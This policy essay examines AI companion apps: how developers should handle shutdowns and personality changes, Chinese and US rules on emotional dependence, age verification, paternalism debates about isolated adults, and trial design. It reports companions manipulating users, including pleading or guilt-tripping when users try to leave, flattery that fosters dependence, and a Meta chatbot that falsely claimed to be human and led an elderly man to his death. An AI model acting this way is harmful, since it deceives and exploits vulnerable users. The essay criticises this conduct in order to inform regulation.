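The research on identity supports **changing as little as possible** about a companion. Replika could have refused sexual requests in the companion's usual affectionate voice instead of bluntly changing the subject. It could also have explained that the company had changed the rules, so that users would not take the refusal as personal rejection. Nobody has tested such wording on attached users, but it would take little effort.

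**Notice** gives people time to save their conversations and arrange company for the day the companion changes or is removed. No study has compared users who got notice with similar users who did not, and there is no evidence on the right length, but a few weeks seems a more reasonable minimum than the 11 days Doubao's users had. Yuan and colleagues recommend using the notice to tell users which functions will change, when, and whether the change is permanent. Replika's users knew none of this, so they could not tell whether to wait or let go.

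Users ask for a chance to say goodbye. One of the GPT-4o posts ended, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." But a farewell does not prevent grief. When the companion app Soulmate closed, its users knew beforehand and could say goodbye. The communication researcher Jaime Banks questioned 58 of them around the time of the shutdown and still found "deep grief", as she told Scientific American. Some had turned to the app after a loss or a period of isolation. They knew the chatbot wasn't a person, but told her that their feelings about the connection were real.

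Banks had no comparison group and so could not tell whether users would have felt worse without a farewell. The timing of a farewell probably matters. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, saying goodbye to the coldest chatbot left about one person in six feeling worse towards it. Developers who plan to make a companion more reserved should therefore offer the farewell before the change and let people skip it.

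No trial has tested **exporting conversations**, but demand for it is clear in both Chinese studies and the risk is low. The file should be readable by an ordinary person and include the character's description as well as the chats. The developer should also tell users that a copy on another service may not feel like the same companion.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues are wary of people using these files to resurrect an old chatbot. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary of their paper on OpenAI's developer forum, they want platforms to help users towards new activities and relationships instead of repeated attempts to bring it back. This is sensible advice for someone with friends to return to, but it offers less to a person who has none, for whom a rebuilt companion may be the only one available. Since nobody has compared users who rebuild with users who move on,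 developers have no good reason to withhold the files.

**Gradual change** has the least evidence of the measures here. The same paper recommends a "sunset mode" that winds a companion down slowly. This might give users time to get used to the loss, or it might leave them wondering for weeks why a companion they love seems to be losing interest. A slow change that the company keeps secret would be worst, because users would notice it and have no explanation. A developer that phases out a companion should announce each step.

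Some users will take the change badly however it is made, but the developer knows the date in advance. In 2023, Reddit moderators had to post the hotline numbers themselves. A developer can put crisis information in the app before the change, have staff ready to answer messages that week, and avoid making the switch late at night or just before a holiday, when lonely users are least likely to find anyone else to talk to.

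## Whom the rules cover: children, all adults or users at risk

The Chinese services that closed user-made companions in July 2026 were adapting to rules meant to protect adults as well as children from emotional dependence. American states require companions to respond to suicidal users of any age, but most of their limits on companions' emotional behaviour apply only to children. Neither country has a rule specifically for lonely or isolated people, so adults in this group may get no protection from a manipulative companion, or may lose a helpful one because of a rule meant for other users.

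| Rule | People covered | Limit | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S3008C | All ages | Crisis referral and reminders that the companion is not human | 5 November 2025 |
| Character.AI's own rule | Under-18s | No open-ended chat | November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | All ages, with more for known minors | Disclosure and a suicide protocol; for minors, break reminders and safeguards against sexual material | 1 January 2026 |
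| China's Interim Measures | All ages, with more for minors and older people | No inducing dependence; warnings, two-hour reminders and crisis intervention; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | 15 July 2026 |
| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225 | All ages for crises, minors for manipulation | Safeguards on suicide and self-harm; for minors, no reward loops or simulated abandonment | 1 January 2027 |
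| New York S9051B | Under-18s and anyone whose age the company has not checked | Twelve categories of feature, including simulated emotion and flattery | 1 January 2027 |

### China's rules against emotional dependence

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and study tools are exempt if they don't do this.

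The Measures regulate how a companion behaves, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 8 bans pandering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Under Article 10, providers may not aim to replace social contact or control users' psychology. If a user shows extreme emotion, Article 13 requires the companion to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If a life is clearly in danger, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

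Article 19, which applies to adults, requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and bans it from prolonging the interaction to keep them. These rules are close to the ban on pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye, which is the session limit with the best supporting evidence.

The Measures do not ban endearments, simulated feelings or romance between an AI companion and an adult, and Article 6 encourages companionship services for older people. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a 2026 commentary by the Chinese lawyers Duan (段), Wang (王) and colleagues, explains that the rules target manipulation through simulated emotion, not emotional expression itself.

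The Measures never define emotional dependence, which makes it hard to tell dependent users from others. As Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* puts it, "One person's harmless comfort is another's dependency". Providers must assess the safety of their service before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service and how it handles crises, but it has no separate category for dependence, so a company could pass without finding out whether its users depend on their companions.

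According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000). These are small, but regulators can also shut a service down, and app stores can remove it. Because the duties are vague and the penalty can be severe, a company has a reason to close a feature it could probably have kept. This may be part of why three large services did so.

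### Whether the two-hour reminder applies to everyone

Sources differ on who must receive China's two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins list it among the duties that apply when a user shows signs of excessive dependence. Just Security says it applies "regardless of age", and Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) lists it separately from the warnings for dependent users.

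The text supports the second reading. In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 18 sets out the two duties in separate sentences. The first requires a provider that finds signs of over-reliance or addiction to remind the user prominently that the content comes from an AI. The second requires the provider to remind the user to watch the time each time continuous use passes two hours. It contains no condition about dependence, so this reminder applies to every user.

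The rule does not require a lockout, and it allows the companion to give the reminder in conversation instead of in a pop-up.

### What American law gives adults

California's SB 243 requires a companion to disclose that it is an AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and requires operators to have a protocol against producing suicide or self-harm content. It requires break reminders every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors. New York's earlier law, S3008C, gives adults slightly more protection. Operators must look for signs of suicidal thinking, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a machine. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to AlgeriaTech. The state passed it as part of its budget, and Pluribus News reports that legislators left out proposals to require parental permission and to make companies liable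 for chatbots that promote self-harm.

Neither law limits how attached an adult may become to a companion or what the companion may do to encourage that attachment. Oregon and Washington address some manipulation, such as messages in which a companion acts as if the user were abandoning it, but only for minors, according to Just Security. Suppose a lonely 45-year-old man in Oregon tries to stop using his companion, and it says it can't bear to be left. From January, state law should protect his 15-year-old niece from that message, but not him. He is also less likely than she is to have someone at home who notices.

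Adults can rely on more general laws, though mostly after harm has occurred. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Duan and colleagues note that the court in the Florida case against Character.AI was willing to consider product liability claims about the app's design. The case settled before trial.

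The United States has no federal law on AI companions. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, but Congress has not passed it. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect young users. Almost a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

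The European Union also has no specific rule on emotional dependence. Its AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and Duan and colleagues report that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk. Italy has fined Replika €5 million, but for violating data protection law.

### New York's twelve restricted features

New York's newer law goes much further into how a chatbot talks. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), better known as S9051B, a companion may not do the following with a minor:

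- suggest that it is human, alive or feels human emotions
- claim or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals or flatter the user
- raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what they wrote
- use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before

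The remaining categories cover deception about the chatbot's nature, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm or drug abuse, encouragement of secrecy or isolation, and putting engagement ahead of safety. The attorney general may add other features that simulate companionship and can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

The evidence supports the restrictions on flattery and pretended distress better than the one on memory. Flattery can damage users' judgement about their own relationships, and pretended distress makes it harder for them to leave. But if a girl tells a chatbot on Sunday that her mother is in hospital, the memory rule bars it from asking on Monday evening how her mother is, although a friend would ask. Memory mattered little to the average adult in the month-long British trial, but it may matter more to a girl if no one else asks about her mother.

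The same restriction could also weaken protection in a crisis. ChatGPT's safety summaries connect signs of danger across conversations, but the law bars the use of earlier mental health information and makes no exception for safety. New York's older law still requires operators to respond to suicidal thinking, so they will have to rely mostly on what a young person writes in the current session. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law and should settle this point early.

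Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, "I'm sorry you're going through that" could be ordinary politeness or a claim to feel sorrow. A cautious company may remove the sentence, which would make its chatbot more like the plain assistant that relieved little loneliness in the 15-minute experiment.

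California took a different approach in September 2026 with a law that requires chatbot developers to publish annual assessments of the risks to children and submit to independent audits, as Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports. The law doesn't list forbidden replies, which leaves more room for a kind chatbot, but it depends on assessors knowing which behaviour harms children. The large trials of warmth and loneliness recruited adults, so neither state had much experimental evidence about children.

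### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Without waiting for these laws, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It first limited their chat to two hours a day, then reduced that limit until the cut-off. Teenagers could still use the app for other things, such as making stories with its characters.

Character.AI withdrew chat from teenagers gradually, with several weeks' notice, which was a chance to learn how young people cope with losing a companion. There seems to be no published evidence of what they did next. Some may have spent the time with friends, while others may have moved to an app with weaker safeguards or entered a false birthday. Character.AI would record a drop in teenage chat in each case, so the drop alone can't show which they did.

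A ban can also leave a lonely teenager with a poor substitute. According to Just Security, a Beijing Daily investigation found only four characters available in the minor mode of Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a classical Chinese tutor and a homework helper. These may be good tutors, but they don't replace a companion for a teenager who opened the app because nobody at school talks to him.

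### Adults who do not verify their age

A law for children can restrict adults because a company has to find out who is a child. S9051B makes this effect explicit. A company may provide the twelve kinds of feature only if it meets two conditions:

1. It has no actual knowledge that the user is under 18.
2. It has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor.

A company that never asks about age may meet the first condition, but it fails the second. It must therefore give everyone in New York, including a woman of 70, the restricted version until it has checked that they are adults (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). Until the attorney general's rules on age checks are in force, ticking a box that says "I am over 18" doesn't count as a check.

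The law partly protects users' privacy. Companies must offer more than one verification method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. They must normally delete the information immediately. Some adults will still refuse. A man who has told a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts has good reason not to let the same company scan his face, and an older person living alone may have nobody to help with the process.

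The restrictions could reach well beyond specialised companion apps. The law covers generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in conversation, and it exempts customer service and research tools only if they can't discuss anything else. The definition seems to include assistants such as ChatGPT, though Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that no court or regulator has ruled on this. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier version because its definition also covered tutoring tools and shopping assistants. A broad definition is a particular drawback for isolated adults, because most people who seek emotional support from AI use general assistants.

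An adult who already has a companion but has not verified her age by 1 January may find that it suddenly denies caring about her and stops mentioning what she told it the week before. Similar changes to Replika caused grief among its users, and this one would come on New Year's Day, when many sources of human help are closed. Companies can reduce the harm by helping users verify their age and telling them beforehand that doing so will preserve the companion's usual manner.

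Strict age checks do not reliably keep children out. Chinese apps can require a phone or national identity number, but Just Security reports that minors use an adult's instead. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 and may move likely minors to a more restricted version. Most adults therefore avoid a check, but those the software mistakes for teenagers lose features.

### Finding users at risk

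A rule that covered only users at risk would avoid restricting everyone else, but a company would first have to identify those users. Hours of use are a poor indicator of who is at risk. A company can learn more from users' conversations, but these are the most private information it holds.

A draft that China's regulators published in December 2025 would have required systems that assess users' emotions, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The regulators retreated slightly in the final Measures, which require providers to identify risks to users while protecting their privacy. But providers must still be able to warn of over-reliance, and the Measures do not explain how to detect it without reading what people write.

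Even accurate software would be wrong about most of the people it flagged on a general assistant. Take OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users are heavily attached, and imagine a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. Among a million users:

1. 1,500 are heavily attached, and the detector flags 1,425 of them.
2. 998,500 are not, and it flags 49,925 of them.
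3. Of the 51,350 people flagged, about 2.8% are heavily attached.

On a companion app where one user in ten was dependent, the same detector would be correct for 68% of the people it flagged. A company should therefore retest a detector before moving it from one kind of service to the other. Where most flags are false, the response must do little harm to people who didn't need it. Asking users how they are getting on is one such response. China's rule fits this fairly well, since over-reliance triggers only a reminder, and providers contact another person only when there is serious danger.

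The Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026) argue for more targeted protection in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They object that the Measures sort users only by age, so an adult with a serious mental illness gets no special safeguards. They contrast this with the EU's AI Act, which also recognises vulnerability due to disability or social and economic situation. Loneliness is not a named category in the Measures or the Act.

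Dong and Wang propose screening people before they can use highly immersive features such as a customised partner. A provider would combine questionnaires, behaviour and any medical reports the user chose to supply, then adjust the service to the level of risk and repeat the assessment over time. Users could challenge the result and ask for a human to review it. Dong and Wang accept that an old diagnosis may be misleading and that mental health information is sensitive, and they would ban using this information for advertising or pricing. A user who answers honestly could still lose the companion, which gives a distressed person a reason to hide their distress.

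Dong and Wang's proposal is hardest on isolated people. Users with mental health problems would name a contact, who would have to consent to emotional companionship services. Dong and Wang insist that this should not decide who gets access, but they would also allow providers to restrict or close immersive features for high-risk users who have nobody to supervise or step in. Someone could then lose a companion because they have no one else. The existing Measures have a milder version of the same flaw, since they direct providers to ask for a guardian or emergency contact and to call that person in a crisis. Providers could let users name a doctor, a social worker or a local support service instead, if that service agrees.

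## Adult choice and protection from dependence: the arguments

Dong and Wang propose a rule that lets a company withdraw a companion from a high-risk adult. The rule assumes that it can be acceptable to overrule that adult's choice, and people who agree about every trial result can still disagree about that. Their disagreement is part of an older debate in moral philosophy about when it is right to protect people from their own decisions.

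### Soft and hard paternalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, people act paternalistically when they interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy, without consent, only because they believe it will do that person good. Soft paternalists intervene when a choice is uninformed or involuntary, while hard paternalists will sometimes override even an informed, voluntary choice.

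In John Stuart Mill's example, a man who cannot understand a warning is about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he does and still wants to. A hard paternalist might keep holding him back even then.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the distinction in *Harm to Self*. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, quotes his definition of hard paternalism as protecting competent adults "from the harmful consequences even of their fully voluntary choices". For Feinberg, a choice is less voluntary if the person is under pressure, is mistaken about a relevant fact, is too upset to think clearly or has hardly considered it. The choice only has to be voluntary enough, and the standard rises with the size and permanence of the possible harm. By this standard,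 someone can try a companion app on a whim, because deleting it is easy, but should think more carefully before cutting off a sister on the app's advice.

The table applies this scale to an adult who knows what a companion is and has chosen it freely.

| Limit | Soft or hard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder that it is not human | Soft | It gives information and leaves the choice open |
| No guilt at goodbye | Soft | It helps users do what they have already decided to do |
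| Crisis referral | Soft if the user can decline, harder if the company contacts someone against their wishes | A crisis may impair judgement |
| Time limit | Soft as a prompt, hard as a lockout | A lockout overrules a user who wants to continue |
| Less warmth | Soft as a setting users can change, hard as a fixed rule | A fixed rule also binds people who understand the risk |
| No romance | Hard | It rules out a relationship the user has knowingly chosen |
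| Removal of a persona or model | Hard, if the aim is to protect users | It ends a relationship the user wants to keep |

A lockout might count as soft paternalism if the user is drunk or manic. It also matters who imposes the limit. A company that has never offered romance takes nothing from anyone, whereas a law against all romantic companions removes that option. Such a law can be paternalistic even if it restricts only companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a ban on making cigarettes, which is paternalistic because it protects smokers from a harm they accept.

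### Adults as judges of their own lives

Supporters of adult choice argue that adults know their own circumstances better than a regulator does, and that talking to an AI companion seldom harms anyone else, so they should decide for themselves. Mill thought a person's way of living was best "because it is his own mode". Feinberg wrote that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", which gives people the right to make even bad decisions about their own lives.

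Some users give their own reasons for turning to AI companions. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 adults in at least eight countries who had used AI companions for four months to five years. An autistic participant felt safer confiding in an AI because people had judged them for oversharing. Another, who had had bad experiences with dating, said of a companion, "I know he won't hurt me". All 20 came from Reddit forums about AI companions, so the interviews show how committed users reason but not how typical those users are.

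People can be wrong about what an AI companion does for them. In the three-week Replika trial, some participants credited the app with social benefits that the questionnaires did not detect. This finding undermines the claim that users choose well, but not Feinberg's claim that the choice is theirs even if they choose badly.

Arneson, who defends hard paternalism, answers Feinberg by arguing that interference comes in degrees, from a seat-belt law to a theocracy that dictates how everyone lives. If the interference is slight and the person's good is at great risk, he considers it fanatical to insist on the right to be left alone. By this reasoning, a reminder needs little justification, but taking away someone's AI partner of two years would need proof of a large benefit, which no study has provided.

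### When there is nobody else

Some isolated people have nobody to turn to except an AI companion. If comfort from a machine is better than none, a limit that removes it without replacing it leaves them worse off.

In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), the psychologist Paul Bloom describes an 80-year-old with dementia whose family has stopped visiting because conversation has become difficult. A chatbot would talk to this person for hours, no matter how often they repeated themselves.

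The therapist Amy Sutton similarly argues in TechRadar's *Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful* that AI "fills a vital gap" for people whom human relationships have repeatedly failed or who can't get suitable services. She says bans "may just push the issue elsewhere", but she still wants more regulation because most of these tools are built to keep users coming back.

The no-alternative argument applies to fewer people than it appears to. One of Eom and Renner's participants dealt with more than a hundred people a day at work but missed deeper conversation. Another chatted with an AI on the couch while their husband was upstairs programming. Both lacked a certain kind of conversation, which they might still find elsewhere. The argument also supports allowing some companion, but not one that pleads with its user to stay.

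Bloom proposes asking whether people come to harm more often after talking to a chatbot than after talking to a therapist, a mother or a best friend. That comparison is fair for people who have all three, but for his 80-year-old, talking to a chatbot should be compared with having no one to talk to.

### Who should have to prove their case

Removing a companion causes an immediate loss, while the benefit is only predicted, so opponents conclude that developers should not remove companions until someone shows that users gain from it. The benefit may also be smaller than predicted, because users can switch to other apps. Just Security notes that smaller Chinese apps kept running after the largest services closed their personas, so users may have moved to companies that were slower to comply.

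Gill (2025), in *Synthetic companions, real risks*, wants companies to show that their AI companions support users' development before the products spread further. He compares companions to painkillers, which relieve distress but can cause dependence, and worries that companions may stop users from learning to cope.

Gill's argument is about boys and young men, and is harder to apply to adults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Mill put the burden of proof on those who would restrict an adult of sound mind, and reversed it for children. But governments do stop adults from buying medicines that don't work. A reasonable way to divide the burden would be to require evidence from companies before they launch a feature designed to deepen attachment, and to require anyone who wants to take away an existing companion to show evidence that removal helps.

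### Whether limits insult lonely people

The law lets competent adults marry unsuitable people, drink alone and play video games all weekend. Loneliness doesn't make anyone incompetent, so a restriction imposed because users are lonely denies them a freedom that other people keep. Kantians would object that the restriction treats lonely users as a means to their own good. Bloom has wondered whether colleagues who reject artificial empathy outright lack empathy for the people it could help.

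Feinberg's test avoids this insult because it judges choices rather than types of people. Anyone may choose badly at 2 a.m. or after an app has misled them, so a rule about how companions treat all users implies nothing about lonely users in particular. Screening users and closing features to those who seem ill or isolated does insult them, though it may have other merits.

### Preferences that the product creates

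Critics of companion apps question whether users' choices are really their own. Their argument has this form:

1. A choice deserves respect because it expresses what the person wants.
2. A companion can create the wish to keep using it, for example with flattery or messages such as "I miss you".
3. A user's wish to continue is therefore not enough to justify the product.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that ChatGPT should act like a friend "only if you want it". In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) replies that companies which promise to treat adults like adults are treating them like guinea pigs. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) summarises a related charge by the academics Muldoon and Parke, who use the term "cruel companionship" for companions that exploit loneliness and sell intimacy through designs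 that maximise use.

The month-long British trial gives some support to the second premise, because warmer versions increased people's wish for AI companionship without measurably improving their well-being.

A user's wish to keep talking to a companion can deserve respect even if the companion helped create it, because few preferences arise without outside influence. Friends make people want to see them again, and someone who joins a choir to please a neighbour can come to love singing. A better test than the wish's origin is whether users would still want the companion after learning how the wish arose. A wish to stay because the companion hinted at a secret when the user said goodbye fails this test, since many people who stayed were still trying to leave. A wish that grew from the companion's ordinary affection would probably pass for many users.

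Some of Eom and Renner's participants also stopped or cut back once they had what they wanted. One used a therapeutic chat every day for six months, then deleted it because "I realized I can do it on my own". The argument about manufactured preferences is a good reason to ban particular techniques but a weak one for disregarding what users want.

### A relationship that the company controls

Claypool also describes an imbalance of power between the company and the user. A bargain is fair only if both sides can walk away, and an attached user with no other company can't easily do so. The business can therefore raise prices or misuse private conversations and still keep the customer. He cites a business school case study in which Replika's own research found that heavy users were often struggling with problems such as trauma, terminal illness, divorce or job loss.

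Isolated users' weak bargaining power is a reason to give them better terms, such as the right to take their records to another service, but it has little bearing on how affectionate a companion should be. Tenants with nowhere else to go are also in a weak position, and governments protect them with notice periods and eviction rules rather than by banning renting.

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, thinks the problem is more fundamental than price. A company can decide how a companion responds, change it and end it, all from outside the relationship. Parents can set a nanny's hours or dismiss her, but they can't rewrite her personality overnight. If a companion becomes cold, the user can complain only to the companion, which did not make the decision.

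Lange argues that encouraging someone to rely on you can create obligations even without a formal promise, as when a financial adviser spends months winning a client's trust. Companion companies likewise invite users to expect commitment, but they keep a power that prevents them from guaranteeing it. Lange concludes that such designs are wrong unless something more important justifies them.

He doesn't think disclosure solves the problem. In the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls in love with words that Cyrano secretly gives Christian to say. If she learned this, she would know who wrote the words, but talking to Christian still wouldn't commit Cyrano to them.

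Comfort for someone with no other company might well be important enough to justify the design. Lange's reasoning also counts against some limits, because updating a companion to make it more reserved uses the same power he objects to. His reasoning does not apply to a companion that users run and control on their own computers. It supports duties towards attached users more strongly than it supports making companions less affectionate.

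### Simulated care and deception

A companion shows signs of love but is usually thought to feel nothing. If a caring relationship needs real feeling on both sides, users are accepting an imitation of one, and the company that designed those signs has deceived them. The sociologist Sherry Turkle takes this view: "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". Claypool adds that users who know they are talking to software can still come to believe it has a mind.

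Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, disagrees with Turkle. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by robots, which also fit chatbots:

- false signals about the outside world
- signs of a feeling or ability that the robot may not have
- signals that hide an ability it does have

Danaher thinks a machine's signs of feeling are mostly harmless, because he judges apparent emotions by consistent behaviour, not by what lies behind it. He worries most about hidden abilities, which he calls betrayal. One example in the literature is a robot that seems to look away while a concealed camera keeps recording. The equivalent in a companion app might be a sympathetic conversation that secretly feeds an advertising profile.

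People who reject Danaher's theory of emotion can still doubt that every user is deceived. In a thesis on friendship with robots, Ruby Jean Hornsby distinguishes users who believe a robot is their friend, whom she considers deluded, from those who knowingly play make-believe. Danaher goes further in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, arguing that robots can plausibly be friends in a demanding sense. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* takes a middle position, that people can have some degree of friendship with a robot.

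False claims that users may act on are much harder to defend. Claypool describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had recently had a stroke. A Meta chatbot insisted that it was a real woman and gave him an address. He set out to meet her, fell on the way and died. Feinberg would accept a rule against such claims, because someone misled about a basic fact has not chosen voluntarily. The deception argument therefore supports bans on lying about being human and on hidden uses of data, but not on affection that both the company and the user treat as fiction.

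### Loneliness as a signal

Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, worries about companions that relieve loneliness too well. He argues that loneliness is like hunger, in that the pain pushes people to do something about it, such as text a friend, apologise or try harder to be good company. A companion removes the pain without providing human company, so people who could find that company may stop looking. A flattering companion also spares them criticism they might learn from. Claypool makes the same argument about loneliness as a signal.

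The best answer comes from Bloom himself, who recognizes that some people, especially those who are old or cognitively impaired, can't act on the signal of loneliness, and thinks comforting them is "simply humane". He doesn't call for banning companions for everyone else, and points out that users can ask a companion for less flattery and more disagreement.

It is also uncertain how often comfort dulls the signal. In the French trial, people assigned to talk to AI ate more dinners alone, which suggests that it can. But one of Eom and Renner's participants said that opening up to an AI had made them "more hungry" for social interaction, and Replika users in the three-week trial briefly wanted company more than the word-game players did. Someone who has been lonely for ten years may also have stopped responding to the signal long before downloading an app.

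### Positions between a ban and a free choice

Under opt-in warmth, an AI companion is reserved by default, but adults can change the setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies default settings as nudges, which steer people without removing an option, so a soft paternalist can accept them. Critics will answer that the people most at risk are the most likely to opt in. Lonely users may also be embarrassed to search a menu for affection. Asking every new user whether they want a warmer companion, with a short note on the risks, would spare them the search.

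Self-imposed limits respect choice more, because the user sets them. A woman might decide at lunchtime that her companion should stop at 1 a.m. on work nights, but then want to go on when the time comes. On Feinberg's account, as Arneson explains it, a past voluntary choice may rightly bind a present one, so the app can hold her to her decision without being paternalistic.

It is hard to decide how firm a limit should be when users set it for themselves. A limit they can remove with one tap does nothing, but they could be left alone when they are most distressed if they can't remove it at all. A workable version might let users change the limit starting the next day and make an exception for distress. Nobody appears to have tested such limits in companions, and they can't help users who see no problem with their use.

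The easiest compromise to defend is to protect users from manipulation without capping a companion's affection. People who prize free choice can support it because pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye interferes with choice. Just Security argues that this isn't enough because a product designed to create dependence can do harm whatever it says. That may be true, but regulators can recognise a threat or a plea in a transcript much more easily than they can recognise dependence.

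Companies owe duties of continuity to people who already have a companion. Lange would require notice of changes to a companion's personality, a period in which users can opt out, portable records and help when a service closes. He also suggests independent review of major updates and restrictions on making money from intimate disclosures. A company should not let a companion say "I'll always be here for you" unless the company will honor that promise. Claypool, who wants much stricter rules overall, agrees that companies must help dependent users leave gradually.

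Lange would extend these duties to general assistants that people foreseeably use as companions, unless the developer designs the assistant to disengage from such use. This exemption could backfire. Disengaging is likely to be cheaper than meeting the duties, so the rule could produce colder assistants for people who have no one else. Lawmakers could avoid this by attaching the duties to changes in a product and giving no exemption for pushing users away.

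### A housebound woman who wants a romantic companion

Ruth, a hypothetical example, is 54 and has severe multiple sclerosis. Carers come twice a day, she rarely leaves her flat, and she has one old friend who calls on Sundays. She wants a romantic companion and knows it would be software.

Feinberg would leave the choice to her, since it is informed and she can reverse it. Arneson's view allows others to override it in principle, but only if the benefit is large and her loss of freedom is small. A ban on romance meets neither condition, because it would block an important choice for a gain that nobody has demonstrated. Bloom's exception fits her only partly, because she can't go out to meet people but can still use a phone.

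Claypool would probably allow the companion too, since his suggested measures for adults include warning labels and time limits but not a ban. A time limit would be hard on Ruth, though, because she has few other ways to spend an evening. Turkle would call the romance an illusion. Ruth could answer that she knows this, just as she knows a novel is fiction. Lange would ask what the company owes Ruth if it changes her companion.

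Agarwal and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for high-risk roles and give romantic companions as their example. Their analysis of Reddit posts makes this less convincing, because signs of disruption to daily life were more common with coaches and guardians. Regulating what Ruth's companion does would be better than banning its role. It can be as loving as she likes, as long as it doesn't sulk, claim to suffer or charge her to end a quarrel.

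Suppose that after six months Ruth starts to skip her friend's Sunday calls. Bloom would see this as a sign that the companion has muted the signal of loneliness, as he fears, while Feinberg would still say the decision is hers. The companion need not be neutral about that decision. Knox and colleagues recommend that companions encourage time with friends and family and react positively when users mention other relationships. Ruth's companion could ask after the friend and suggest calling back, without becoming colder if she refuses.

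### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could find out whether people like Ruth see less of their friends after getting a companion, whether users still want one after a few weeks without it, and whether those who lose one find human company or just another app. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on companions' effects as mixed. Clear answers would considerably change the case for limits. If companions reliably drove away isolated people's last friends, even Bloom's exception would be hard to defend. If they led people back to human company, the argument about muted loneliness would fail.

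Other disagreements would remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that whether paternalism does more good than harm is not purely a factual question, because being respected as someone who runs her own life may be part of what is good for a person. Data can't determine how much that respect counts against better health or more friends, or whether comfort is worth less when nobody feels the affection behind it. Suppose two of Ruth's relatives agree that the companion makes her happier every evening and that she has lost half of her Sunday calls because of it. One may think the trade was fair, and the other that pleasant evenings can't replace what she lost. Neither has misunderstood the facts, and Ruth may reasonably think her own answer should count for more than either of theirs.

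## How to test whether a limit helps isolated users

No published trial appears to have tested such a limit on people chosen because they are isolated. Suppose a developer plans to stop its companion from telling users that it loves or misses them. To find out whether this helps, the developer has to decide what should improve, check that the companion stops saying these things, test the new version with isolated people, and keep measuring the results after release.

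### Outcomes for the benefit and the harm

The developer should write down the expected benefit and the feared harm before collecting any data. The benefit might be more time with other people, and the harm might be lonelier evenings.

| Outcome | Possible measure | Result that would count against the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA scale each month, plus short questions on random evenings | Higher scores |
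| Number of contacts | Lubben scale | Fewer people to confide in or call on |
| Depression | A standard questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 | Higher scores |
| Time with people | Hours in person, from a daily diary | Fewer hours |
| Help sought | Contact with a doctor, therapist, crisis line or friend | Fewer distressed people getting help |

The evening questions matter because a monthly questionnaire can miss relief that lasts only a few hours. Zhao and colleagues collected eleven short daily surveys and five longer ones in their trial of two weeks without AI.

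The table omits dependence because it is a poor measure of success. Most of the conversations in which Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance showed no visible harm, and a lower dependence score may only mean that users have lost a source of comfort. Researchers should still record dependence because it can help explain the other results.

A developer that says a limit is harmless should name the largest worsening it would accept, such as an increase of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness, and show that the data rule out anything worse. A result of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small trial will produce that result for almost any limit.

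### What benchmarks can show before release

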